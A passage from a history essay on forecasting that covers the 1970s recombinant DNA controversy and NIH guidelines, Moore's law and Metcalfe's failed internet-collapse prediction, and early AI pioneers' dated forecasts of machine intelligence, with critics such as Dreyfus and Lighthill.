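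The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of this research, issued guidelines in June 1976. A government notice, *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*, acknowledged that they were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory containment and required specially weakened bacteria for riskier experiments. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama had bred one such strain, χ1776, which could not build its cell wall without a nutrient that the human gut does not supply. The guidelines also banned the release of recombinant organisms into the environment. They applied to scientists with federal funding, though most companies complied voluntarily, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982).

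### Critics on both sides

Some outsiders thought the scientists were being reckless. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff, whose measurements had helped Watson and Francis Crick work out the structure of DNA, objected that NIH would be regulating research it also funded, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. In a 1976 letter to *Science*, he warned that "you cannot recall a new form of life". One critic in The Harvard Crimson's *Should Recombinant DNA Work End?* (1976) contrasted the tiny changes by which genes evolve with the transfer of whole genes in a single step. He pointed out that by NIH's own account the hazards could only be "guessed at, speculated about, or voted on".

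The Nobel prize-winning biologist George Wald and his wife, the biologist Ruth Hubbard, opposed a new laboratory at Harvard and took their case to Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts. Vellucci warned that something might crawl out of the laboratory, "such as a Frankenstein". The city council held hearings in the summer of 1976, and Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology agreed to suspend the riskier work. Eight citizens with no stake in the research then studied the evidence and reached a conclusion close to that of the scientists who had one. In February 1977 the council let the research resume under rules that Time called only slightly stricter than NIH's.

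Other scientists thought the danger was imaginary. At Asilomar, Watson called for an end to the pause, and Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months. By 1977 Watson was publicly calling the alarm a mistake. The Harvard bacteriologist Bernard Davis gave a better reason for doubting the danger. To cause an epidemic, a microbe must survive outside the laboratory, infect people, spread between them and compete with rivals already adapted to the same conditions. A foreign gene is far more likely to burden a bacterium than to give it all these abilities. His argument made an epidemic look much less likely than the talk of new forms of life suggested, though it did not rule out an accident.

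### The polyoma tests

The most direct test of the 1974 fear used polyoma, a virus that infects mice and can cause tumours in newborn rodents. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH wanted to know whether bacteria carrying the virus's DNA could infect an animal. They had to work in a maximum-security laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, and still faced a lawsuit to stop the experiment. Fredrickson reports in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that a court refused in March 1978 to block it.

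Polyoma suited the purpose because a very small dose infects mice, and infected mice produce antibodies that a blood test can detect. The researchers inserted the complete viral DNA into plasmids and put these into χ1776. They fed the living bacteria to some mice and injected them into others, then tested the animals' blood. None of the mice that received bacteria with these plasmids became infected, according to results published in *Science* in March 1979.

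The team also inserted the viral DNA into a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. Here the result depended on the number of copies. Polyoma DNA is a ring, and scientists have to cut it to insert it, so a single copy can't easily start an infection. Two copies placed end to end can recombine into a complete ring. Some mice became infected when the researchers injected them with phages carrying two copies, or with the DNA from those phages, but the material was much less infectious than ordinary polyoma virus.

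The living bacteria that Berg and his colleagues had worried about therefore did no detectable harm. But the phage result showed that cloned viral DNA could keep its ability to infect a mammal. NIH stressed the first finding, and some critics stressed the second. Both matter, though a scientist is much more likely to swallow a few bacteria by accident than to inject himself with purified phage.

Grist reported a more serious charge from the historian Susan Wright. She found a transcript of a planning meeting at which scientists admitted that using known pathogens would make more scientific sense but would be politically unwise. One of them called the subject "molecular politics, not molecular biology". She also said that some test animals had developed tumours and that no major journal had published the result. The transcript weakens the tests as evidence about bacteria in general. The claim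 of suppression is less convincing, because *Science* published the phage infections in March and a separate paper on tumour tests in hamsters that September.

*Cloning of cauliflower mosaic virus (CLMV) DNA in Escherichia coli* (Szeto, Hamer and colleagues, 1977) had reported a similar result with a plant virus. The plasmid carrying the virus's DNA did not infect test plants.

### How the rules were relaxed

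The founders changed their minds before the polyoma results came out. Curtiss had sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum supporting the pause, but in 1977 he told NIH that he no longer thought cloning in K-12 was dangerous. In *Draft of letter on recombinant DNA legislation (with edits by Daniel Nathans)*, Berg called the earlier fears "exaggerated and unwarranted". He cited more than 250 investigations that had caused no apparent harm, and said infection experts agreed that a bit of foreign DNA could not turn K-12 into a pathogen.

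The 250 investigations were weak evidence. Even if each had a 1-in-85 chance of causing harm, all 250 would have been harmless about one time in twenty. The letter was also part of a campaign against regulation, at a time when members of Congress had introduced a dozen bills. The experts' opinion deserves more weight because it rested on decades of work on how bacteria cause disease. Fredrickson, who ran NIH at the time, later wrote that the molecular biologists should have consulted such experts when they drew up the guidelines.

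NIH had not included a procedure for revising the guidelines, so they barely changed for two and a half years. A revised version that took effect on 2 January 1979 exempted many experiments and reduced the precautions for others. NIH then amended it several times a year. By about 1982 local institutions had taken over most of the supervision that remained. Some of the Asilomar organisers had wanted to go faster and make the remaining rules voluntary. LeRoy Walters, who served on NIH's advisory committee, estimated in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the episode had delayed the research by two or three years at most.

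### Were the founders wrong, or were the precautions effective?

The lack of accidents before 1979 proves little, because the founders' warning may have prevented the harm they feared. Better evidence comes from the years afterwards, when scientists moved the same experiments to ordinary laboratories. If strict containment had been preventing epidemics, they should then have started to appear. Scientists also ran far more experiments, and companies began growing recombinant bacteria in tanks of thousands of litres. Yet the National Library of Medicine reports that three decades of research produced no new epidemic pathogen by accident. The founders therefore seem to have overestimated the risk of routine cloning.

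Weak bacteria did contribute to this record, but mostly they were bacteria that researchers already used rather than the ones the guidelines called for. K-12 was already the usual choice for cloning in 1974. Scientists had cultured it from a patient in the 1920s, and after half a century in laboratories it had lost much of its ability to live in people. χ1776 was much harder to grow, and most researchers stopped using it as soon as the rules allowed. The founders' main error was probably to underestimate how safe their existing methods were.

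This evidence does not cover the experiments that Asilomar deferred. Scientists who work with dangerous microbes or toxin genes still use strict containment, so nobody knows what would have happened without it. The general fear that an added gene could make a microbe more harmful was correct. In 2001 Australian researchers who were trying to make mice infertile reported that they had put a mouse gene into mousepox, which, unlike K-12, was already a pathogen. The modified virus killed mice that were naturally resistant to mousepox, and even some vaccinated ones.

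### What the founders left out

The Asilomar statement predicted that the technique would have practical uses and that large-scale applications in industry, medicine and agriculture might cause serious problems. It did not discuss who would own the results, although Stanford had already applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and human insulin from recombinant bacteria went on sale in 1982. Ananda Chakrabarty of General Electric, who attended Asilomar, won a Supreme Court case in 1980 that allowed patents on living organisms.

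The founders also did not foresee the public conflict over modified crops. After the crops went on sale in the 1990s, European protesters destroyed field trials, supermarkets withdrew products, and the European Union approved no new modified crops for several years. Much of the dispute concerned labelling and corporate control of seeds, which laboratory containment could not have settled. There had been some warning of such conflict. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a 2025 history, shows that journalists and scientists were already arguing about human genetic engineering before 1974. The organisers of Asilomar kept to the narrower question of laboratory safety, on which they expected to agree.

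The most serious omission was deliberate misuse. One Asilomar working group had recommended an international treaty against military uses, but the final statement did not mention weapons. As the conference ended, a Soviet delegate said a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. At the time, his government was setting up a secret programme to make biological weapons, which included work on genetically engineered microbes.

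Berg died in 2023. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) describes his reluctance to answer when asked whether he regretted speaking out. In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary, and this time the programme included biological weapons and the release of modified organisms, along with AI. Participants also discussed "mirror life", hypothetical bacteria built from mirror images of natural molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. Two months earlier, 38 scientists, some of whom had been working towards making such bacteria, had argued in *Science* that nobody should create them without convincing evidence that they would be safe.

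## Moore's law and Metcalfe's forecast that the internet would collapse

In 1965 Gordon Moore predicted that the number of transistors and other components on an integrated circuit, or chip, a single piece of silicon, would double every year for ten years. His forecast is much easier to check than the fears of the biologists at Asilomar, because he gave a number and a year. In 1995 Robert Metcalfe, co-inventor of the Ethernet system for linking nearby computers, predicted that the internet, which was also growing exponentially, would collapse in 1996.

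### Five points on a graph

Moore was research director of Fairchild Semiconductor, one of the first companies to sell integrated circuits. *Electronics* magazine had asked him for a ten-year forecast. Most customers still found chips too expensive, and he wanted to persuade them that prices would fall.

In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) based his argument on cost. Putting more components on a piece of silicon makes each one cheaper, because the piece costs about the same to process. But a single flaw can ruin a chip, and complex chips fail more often. So the cost per component is lowest at a certain number of components. Moore put that number at 50 in 1965 and expected it to reach about 1,000 in 1970 and 65,000 in 1975.

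He had very little data. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew his line through five points. The first was a single transistor that Fairchild introduced in 1959, and the last was a chip with about 60 components that was still in its laboratory. The number had roughly doubled every year, and he assumed it would go on doing so:

1959: 2⁰ = 1 component

1965: 2⁶ = 64 components

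1975: 2¹⁶ = 65,536 components

Moore later said he had "blindly extrapolated", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's foundation stone* (2015). This was too modest, because he had also checked whether a chip with 65,000 components was physically possible. Existing methods could fit 500 components along an inch, or 250,000 in a square inch, so 65,000 would need about a quarter of a square inch. He saw no fundamental reason why most chips should fail, and he explained why flat circuits would not overheat. Simon Newcomb had made hardly any such calculations before dismissing the aeroplane.

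Moore (1995) reported in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* that the most complex chip on sale in 1975 was a memory with about 32,000 components. He had predicted twice as many, so the number had doubled nine times instead of ten. That error is small for a forecast of a thousandfold increase.

The score is slightly generous, though. Moore had forecast the number of components per chip that would give the lowest cost per component, but he checked the forecast against the most complex chip available. Mollick (2006), in *Establishing Moore's Law*, also noticed that Moore's 1975 graph had no chips from 1965 to 1968. Moore explained in 1979 that no product from those years had come close to the possible limit. Including them would have made the progress look much less regular.

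### Home computers and wristwatches

Moore also predicted what people would use chips for.

| Use | What Moore expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Home computers | Computers, "or at least terminals connected to a central computer" | Ready-built models sold widely from 1977 |
| Cars | "Automatic controls" | Electronic engine controls spread from the late 1970s |
| Communications | Personal portable equipment | Hand-held mobile phones went on sale in 1983 |
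| Watches | An electronic watch needed only a display | Digital watches went on sale in 1972 |
| Telephone exchanges | Chips would switch calls | Came true from the 1970s |

All five came true, but he gave no dates for them, and most took longer than the ten years his article covered. Scientific American's *Moore's Law Keeps Going, Defying Expectations* (2015) also lists self-driving cars among his predictions, which reads too much into his phrase "automatic controls".

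Like Edison, Moore named the right uses but did not rank them very well. He thought the "biggest potential" lay in large systems, such as telephone networks, but personal computers and then mobile phones became enormous markets for chips. He also did not mention the microprocessor, a complete processor on one chip, which made home computers affordable. Intel, which he co-founded in 1968, began selling one in 1971.

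### The 1975 revision

In *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975), Moore looked at where the growth had come from. Doubling every year since 1959 would have multiplied the number of components on a chip by about 65,000. He calculated that chips had become 20 times larger in area and that finer lines let manufacturers fit 32 times as many components into the same area, which together explained a 640-fold increase. The remaining factor of about 100 came from better design, mainly from using space that earlier chips had wasted.

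That last source of growth was nearly exhausted. In the newest memory chips, called charge-coupled devices, the components already lay almost side by side, and Moore thought cleverer design could add at most another factor of four. Without gains from design, growth would depend on larger chips and finer lines. These had produced a 640-fold increase in 16 years, a doubling about every 21 months, which Moore rounded to two years.

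Moore was right about the new, slower rate of doubling but wrong about when it would begin. He expected yearly doubling to continue for about five more years because he knew Intel was developing much larger charge-coupled memories. But stray particles from the chips' packaging erased the stored data, and Intel never sold the larger versions. The slowdown began at once. "I knew too much", Moore (2006) wrote in *Moore's Law at 40*. An outsider who had read only his published analysis might have made a better forecast, much as Franck's group made a better prediction about the Soviet bomb without General Groves's secret figures for uranium.

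The trend lasted far longer than the ten years he predicted in 1965. Mollick measured the density of 43 memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s and found that it had doubled about every 26 months. Nvidia's H100 processor of 2022 has 80 billion transistors, which is about 21 doublings from the 32,000 components of 1975, or one every 2.2 years.

No single forecast held for six decades. Mollick argues that Moore's law looks so accurate partly because people kept revising it. It began as a claim about the number of components per chip that made each component cheapest, became a rule about memory chips, and later covered processor speed. Journalists often gave the doubling time as 18 months, a figure Moore said he had never used.

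### Foresight or a shared target?

Moore's law could also have come true because the industry set out to fulfil it. For the first ten years this seems unlikely, at least outside Moore's own companies. Moore told Mollick that even in 1975 he did not think anyone was planning a business around his forecast. Lécuyer (2020), however, in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, describes Moore deliberately using the law to push his engineers, sell chips and outcompete other firms. Both accounts may be true, since Fairchild and Intel could have followed the forecast before other companies took notice.

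Competition soon made the pace hard for chip companies to ignore. Around 1980 American companies delayed their next generation of memory chips while they tried out new techniques. In earlier years the rest of the industry would probably have waited for them, but Japanese companies improved their existing designs, reached the market almost two years ahead of the Americans and took most of the sales. After that, a company that fell behind the trend could lose its business.

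Later the industry wrote the trend into a plan. Chipmakers cannot produce finer lines until other companies supply suitable machines and materials, so they all need to be ready at about the same time. The US Semiconductor Industry Association first published its National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors in 1994, as Semiconductor Digest recounts. It called for a new generation of chips about every three years, with lines 0.7 times as wide as before. Since 0.7 × 0.7 is about 0.5, each component would take up about half the area. According to Lécuyer, Moore and his closest associates established the roadmaps, partly because Intel depended on its suppliers to keep up.

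Moore recalled that once companies recognised the three-year cycle, they tried to get ahead of one another by moving to a two-year one, so progress sped up. In the Scientific American interview *Gordon E. Moore*, he agreed that his law had become in one respect a self-fulfilling prophecy.

An industry can meet a shared target only if the technology allows it. Lewis Strauss hoped nuclear power would make electricity too cheap to meter, and it did not, even though he had a government agency behind him. Chipmakers were fortunate that smaller transistors were also cheaper and faster and used less power, so they rarely had to give up one improvement to get another. It seems fair to credit Moore with foresight for the first decade. The later success owed much more to organised effort, for which he also deserves some credit.

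### Forecasts that the trend would end

People who knew the industry well repeatedly expected progress to stop. In the industry's early years, Moore himself argued that silicon wafers, the discs from which manufacturers cut chips, could not usefully be wider than three-quarters of an inch, because the crystal beyond that size was so poor that no chips would work. By 2006 the industry used wafers 12 inches wide.

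Most of the later warnings concerned lithography, the use of light to print circuits on silicon. Finer lines generally need shorter wavelengths of light, which are harder to produce and focus. Many in the industry expected the method to fail by the mid-1980s, and some companies spent heavily on replacements. In 1995 Moore doubted that conventional optics would work comfortably at 0.18 microns (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre) and called anything smaller "terra incognita". About ten years later, manufacturers were making the 0.09-micron generation of chips with ultraviolet light.

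In another 1990s interview, Semiconductor Digest's *Moore's Law extended*, Moore reported a colleague's estimate that the industry would reach 0.05 microns around 2017. Transistors might stop working properly at that size, and he expected the number on a chip to double only every four or five years after that. Manufacturers reached such dimensions in the 2000s, and the transistors still worked. Moore understood the obstacles in detail but did not foresee how engineers would get around them. He said in 1995 that he had never seen more than a couple of generations ahead and had "learned not to predict an insurmountable roadblock".

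Extending every trend would have been no safer. Moore remarked in 1975 that wafers were growing about as fast as chips and would continue to grow. An Intel colleague later calculated that, at this rate, wafers would be 57 inches wide by 2000. The magazine that interviewed Moore also printed projections that processors would have a billion transistors and run at 10 gigahertz within 15 years. Processors did reach a billion transistors, but their speed levelled off at around 4 gigahertz in the mid-2000s because faster chips produced too much heat.

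In September 2022 the head of Nvidia called Moore's law dead and the head of Intel disagreed, according to the encyclopedia entry *Moore's law*. Who was right depends partly on which version of the law they meant. Manufacturers were still putting more transistors on a chip, but the cost of each transistor was no longer falling as it once had. Moore's original article was about cost.

### Metcalfe and the internet

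Robert Metcalfe developed Ethernet in 1973 and later founded the networking company 3Com. Like Elisha Gray, he is hard to classify, because he helped invent a technology that the internet uses but did not create the internet. Still, few people knew more about computer networks. In his *InfoWorld* column of 4 December 1995, he noted that most forecasts for 1996 depended on the internet's continuing exponential growth. He predicted instead that the internet would "go spectacularly supernova and in 1996 catastrophically collapse" (quoted in an Elon University database).

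Metcalfe gave about ten reasons for expecting the internet to collapse. Traffic already overloaded the network at times, and flat monthly fees would not cover the cost of new capacity. Local telephone companies had little reason to offer faster connections, and rival standards would divide the web. Investors would notice that they were losing money, and advertisers would find that most visitors had gone back to television. Small online payments cost 50 cents or more to process, according to Elon University's *From the Ether*, and this was too much for most trade. He also expected security breaches to drive companies onto private networks.

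Many of these problems were real, but they would not all have had the same effect. If users lost interest, the network would have less traffic to carry and be less likely to overload. Metcalfe joked about this, writing that the internet could not pay for continued growth but would not have any.

Khare (1996), *Metcalfe reiterates Inet collapse theory*, reproduces a March 1996 column in which Metcalfe cited market research on the web's growth. Active users had risen from 1 million in 1994 to 8 million in 1995, and the researchers expected more than 200 million in 2000. Metcalfe was also optimistic about the long run, but he stood by his forecast that the internet would collapse in 1996.

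The internet kept growing. Its worst failure that year was at America Online, where 6.2 million customers lost service for 19 hours, according to the South China Morning Post's *Ethernet pioneer admits to gigalapse*. Metcalfe had by then defined a collapse as a "gigalapse", a single failure causing a billion lost user-hours. The America Online failure caused about 118 million, about an eighth of that.

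Metcalfe's original column had not defined a collapse. *Re: Metcalfes "imminent death of the internet" prediction* (England, 1996) quotes a much looser test attributed to him, which counted any outage that cut off more than 50,000 people for over an hour. The America Online failure easily met that test, but it involved only one company. In *Was Bob a year too early?* (Bradner, 1997), the network engineer Scott Bradner objected that the internet is a collection of many providers, so trouble at one does not bring down the rest. He still thought demand might soon outrun the supply of cables and equipment. Within a few years, however, telephone companies had laid far more cable than they could use.

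Metcalfe had promised to eat his column if he was wrong. On 10 April 1997, at a web conference in Santa Clara, California, he first offered to eat a cake iced to look like it. The audience booed, according to a Reuters report reposted by MacMullen (1997) in *Bob gets his just desserts*. He then tore up the column, blended it with liquid and ate it with a spoon. In a message to network operators, *Eating My Collapse Column* (Metcalfe, 1997), he wrote "I was wrong", but also "I stand by my story", because he thought the operators had been lucky. His warnings may have encouraged some of them to improve their networks, but their paying customers already gave them a reason to do so.

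### What a measured trend adds

When Moore had no trend to extrapolate from, he did not judge forecasts especially well. In 1964, while working on his article, he considered predictions that executives of other chip companies had made at a conference. Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments expected that in about a decade the industry would be making 750 million logic gates (the basic switching circuits of a computer) a year. Harry Knowles of Westinghouse predicted 250,000 gates on a single wafer. Moore thought Haggerty was perceptive and Knowles was ridiculous, but the industry later achieved what Knowles had predicted, and Haggerty's figure proved far too low.

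Another executive, Lester Hogan of Motorola, expected a finished wafer to cost $10. Moore later pointed out that the three forecasts made no sense together. At 250,000 gates per wafer, 750 million gates would need only 3,000 wafers, so the whole industry's yearly output would cost $30,000 to make. Moore predicted much more accurately by plotting five points than by judging what was plausible.

A trend reflects all the problems people have solved so far, so a forecaster who extends it does not have to know how they will solve the next one. Metcalfe could name the internet's problems, but he had no measure of how they compared with the problems already solved, or with the money and engineers that the internet's growth was attracting. In 1975 Moore had better grounds for predicting a change, because he had measured the sources of growth separately and could show that one was running out.

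But Moore could use his graph to predict only the number of components on a chip, not what people would do with them. Similarly, the trends that researchers now measure in the abilities of AI models don't show how people will use those models.

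## AI pioneers' forecasts from Turing to Hinton

Gordon Moore could count the components on a chip, but nobody knew how to measure a machine's distance from human intelligence. Several founders of AI gave dates for their forecasts anyway. Popular lists often misdate these forecasts or drop their qualifications. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, tracked down many of the originals and read them in context. The earliest come from the British mathematician Turing (1950) and from Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, the text of a talk Herbert Simon gave in November 1957.

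| Forecaster | Event | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | After five minutes of questions, people would tell a computer from a human no more than 70% of the time | About 2000 | Came true by 2025 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer would be world chess champion | 1967 | A computer beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer would discover and prove an important new theorem | 1967 | 1996 at the earliest |
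| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer would write music that critics valued | 1967 | No agreed date |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Most theories in psychology would be programs, or statements about programs | 1967 | Has not happened |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines would be able to do any work a man can do | 1980 | Not yet |
| I. J. Good, 1965 | A machine would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity (more likely than not) | 2000 | Not yet |
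| Marvin Minsky, 1967 | The problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" | "Within a generation", so about 1997 | Not by then, though arguably close in 2026 |

All eight forecasts missed their deadlines. At least three have since come true, including some that sceptics thought digital computers could never fulfil.

### Turing's five-minute test

Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss, so he replaced it with a game. A questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Turing expected that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits, or 125 megabytes, would often be mistaken for the person.

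His estimate of the hardware was very good, since a new home computer had about that much working memory in 2000, but the programs took longer. In 2014 a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy convinced 10 of 30 judges in London that it was human. That just met Turing's standard, but judges could attribute the program's mistakes to the boy's age and imperfect English. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen published much stronger evidence in 2025. In their five-minute games, questioners talked to a person and a language model at the same time. Questioners took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it had been told to adopt a particular character, so they were right only 27% of the time, far below Turing's 70%.

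Turing also believed that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". This forecast is harder to score because people in 2000 did say that a slow computer was thinking, but mostly as a figure of speech, and plenty of philosophers would contradict the literal claim even now. Turing presented both beliefs as conjectures. He also allowed the most time of anyone in the table and had the smallest proportional error. His imitation game took about 75 years instead of 50, while chess took almost 40 instead of 10.

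### Four forecasts for 1967

Simon and Newell had written one of the first AI programs with J. C. Shaw. It proved 38 of 52 theorems from a standard work on logic. The program used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to pick promising sequences of steps instead of trying every possible one, and its inventors believed that people solve problems the same way. In the talk, excerpted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), Simon admitted that examples of such programs were "still very few" but announced that the world now had "machines that think, that learn, and that create".

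He assumed that more of the same methods would solve harder problems. Many of the founders also wrongly thought that whoever understood good chess would understand thinking in general. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997 by examining up to 200 million positions a second, which no human player does, but it could not hold a conversation or recognise a face.

Whether the theorem forecast came true depends on what "discover" means. In 1996 a program by William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since the 1930s. AI has since proved better-known conjectures, but in all these cases people had posed the problem and the machines found only the proof.

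The forecast about music had an even vaguer standard. When Simon spoke, a computer at the University of Illinois was already composing in the style of Palestrina, and a judge he trusted found the results interesting. Forty years later, an audience at the University of Oregon mistook a piece by David Cope's composing program for Bach. Critics never agreed on when computer music acquired "considerable aesthetic value", so this forecast can't be scored precisely.

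### Human-level machines

Simon's most quoted forecast is that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Lists usually date it to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book, but Muehlhauser found it in a text from 1960, so its deadline was 1980. The lists also leave out the second half of the forecast, in which Simon expected people to keep some jobs because of comparative advantage. Even if machines are better at everything, it makes economic sense to use them where their lead is greatest and leave the rest to people. He thought people would keep manual work in rough surroundings, such as driving earth-moving equipment, along with some unstructured problem-solving and services that depend on meeting face to face.

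Simon's forecast of AI's effects has held up much better than his forecast of its capabilities, so quoting only the latter makes him look like a worse forecaster than he was. Machines did take over calculation and record-keeping first, and in 2026 AI is still far better at desk work than at construction work.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, repeatedly changed his forecast. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until somewhere between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he named 1978. Three years later he thought it more probable than not that an "ultraintelligent machine" would arrive before 2000. In 1970 he put it at about 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than his 1962 estimate. Good built no AI systems, so he is only loosely an originator. But he was unusual in stating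 probabilities and ranges, and his 1962 estimate of the cost, between about $50 million and $5 billion, looks reasonable beside what companies now spend on training a single model.

Marvin Minsky, co-founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), predicted in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". Machines had not done so when he died in 2016. In 1967 he wrote that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". As of late 2026, AI can do useful work in nearly every intellectual field, so his description looks fair now, about two generations after he wrote it.

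In November 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting, in three to eight years, a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being". This is the forecast most often held against him, but he denied making it and wrote a long rebuttal, which Muehlhauser could not find. The article is certainly unreliable. Its author, Brad Darrach, called Turing "Ronald" and wrote that a Stanford robot was nearly ready to explore the moon on its own, when it could barely manage a straight corridor. One of the robot's builders said that nobody had demonstrated it for Darrach.

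Minsky later claimed to have agreed with his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years. Muehlhauser found no trace of this estimate before 1977, so it may reflect what both men had learned by then. The *Life* quotation should not count for or against anyone's foresight.

### Doubters inside the field

The optimists were not typical of AI's pioneers. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, helped to organise the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College that launched AI. In 1961 he suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a new kind of computer, in which no single component had a simple job that could be described and only groups of components performed a function. This is a good description of a modern neural network, a program that learns by adjusting the connections between many simple units. In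 1963 Shannon wrote that research on imitating the brain's nerve cells had "a long-range future", but he expected no spectacular results for a decade or two, and they took nearly five decades.

At the same 1961 discussion, McCarthy and Minsky tried to win over John Pierce, a research director at Bell Laboratories who admitted he was no expert on computers. Minsky doubted that a large computer of the day, given more memory, could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, but he thought it possible. (A 2015 smartphone was nearly three million times faster.) He was also willing to bet that such a computer could read handwriting faster than a person. Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Five years later he chaired a committee that saw no immediate prospect of machine translation of general scientific texts, and the US government stopped funding the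 research.

In 1972, the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists working in or near the field when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. About 27% expected this within 20 years, the kind of short timeline for which AI's founders are notorious, while 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said more than 50. The largest group was right, since no computer had matched an adult across the full range of mental tasks by 2022.

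### Dreyfus and Lighthill

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the most thorough attack from outside the field. His RAND paper, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), described a repeated pattern of quick success followed by unexpected difficulty. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation without getting a usable translator. Simon and Newell's chess program lost its last official game, in 1960, to a ten-year-old beginner. Another researcher had promised in 1960 that machines would be proving interesting theorems about numbers within three years, but this did not happen.

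Dreyfus thought these failures had a common cause. Computers of the time needed every fact and rule spelled out, but people do not. Among other things, people can notice a promising part of a chessboard without counting through the moves, see which facts in a messy problem matter, and tolerate ambiguity until the context clears it up. He argued that a programmer could not simply add these abilities. The meanings of nearby words depend on one another, so a machine that must fix each meaning before the others cannot settle any of them. A program added to pick out the relevant facts would itself need another program to determine what is relevant.

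From this argument he worked out which activities digital computers could master.

| Activity | Dreyfus's judgment in 1965 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Draughts, simple logic, reading typed pages | Suitable for computers | Came true |
| Chess and go | Possible only to a small extent | Programs beat the chess champion in 1997 and a leading go player in 2016 |
| Proofs in areas of mathematics where no mechanical procedure settles every question | Possible only to a small extent | AI has proved major open conjectures |
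| Translating natural language with understanding | Out of reach | In everyday use |
| Solving riddles | Out of reach | Language models do it routinely |
| Recognising varied and distorted patterns | Out of reach | Neural networks rivalled people on some tests by the mid-2010s |

AI researchers reacted with hostility. Minsky's colleague Seymour Papert drafted a long reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, with a chapter headed "Liars?" about the charges against Simon. Critics also mocked Dreyfus for saying that a computer could never play chess. He had written only that no program could yet play "even amateur chess", but he had not expected rapid improvement, and in 1967 an MIT program beat him.

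In 2016 Muehlhauser judged Dreyfus's critique of the methods of the 1960s largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. That still seems fair, since hand-written rules never produced good translation or reliable vision. But Dreyfus also concluded that progress "must await computers of an entirely different sort". He accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate a brain, but dismissed the idea because it would take far too long. Neural networks now run on ordinary digital chips, and they learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. A language model adjusts its representation of each word to fit the words around it, without first fixing the representation of any of them.

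Whether Dreyfus or the founders forecast better therefore depends on when their forecasts are judged. A funder planning in 1965 for the next ten years would have done well to believe Dreyfus. Over sixty years, Simon's claims about chess and theorems proved closer to the truth than the limits Dreyfus predicted. The encyclopedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence* quotes Dreyfus as saying in 2007, "I figure I won and it's over". Five years later, a neural network from Geoffrey Hinton's laboratory in Toronto won a photograph-recognition contest by a wide margin, and the current AI boom began.

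James Lighthill, an eminent British applied mathematician, had more influence on funding. The Science Research Council asked him to assess the field, and his 1973 report, *Artificial Intelligence*, gave a lay person's impressions after two months of reading and talking to researchers. He was fairly hopeful about automating particular tasks and about using computers to study the brain, but he saw little future in trying to build general-purpose robots that would connect the two. His main objection was the combinatorial explosion. A program with 30 options at each step faces 810,000 sequences after four steps and more than 600 million after six, so methods that work on toy problems fail on real ones.

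According to the encyclopedia article *Lighthill report*, Lighthill predicted that within 25 years automation would become ordinary engineering, brain modelling would join psychology and neurobiology, and researchers would abandon the work in between. By 1998 the first two parts were roughly true. General-purpose AI had fallen out of fashion, but researchers had not given it up, and it now attracts most of the money in the field. McCarthy observed in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill named many authors but cited no specific papers.

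Lighthill's forecast was also partly self-fulfilling. The British government used his report to justify ending its support for AI at all but two universities, so the decline that followed in Britain is poor evidence of his foresight. His point about combinatorial explosion was sound, but it led him to a wrong forecast because he did not anticipate that later programs would learn from data which options to ignore.

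### Ninety-five predictions of human-level AI

Famous forecasts may be unrepresentative. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, used a larger collection of 257 predictions about AI, which two researchers had gathered by searching the literature since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each to a single year by taking the midpoint of a range or the year to which the forecaster gave a 50% chance, and he used his judgment on phrases such as "during this century".

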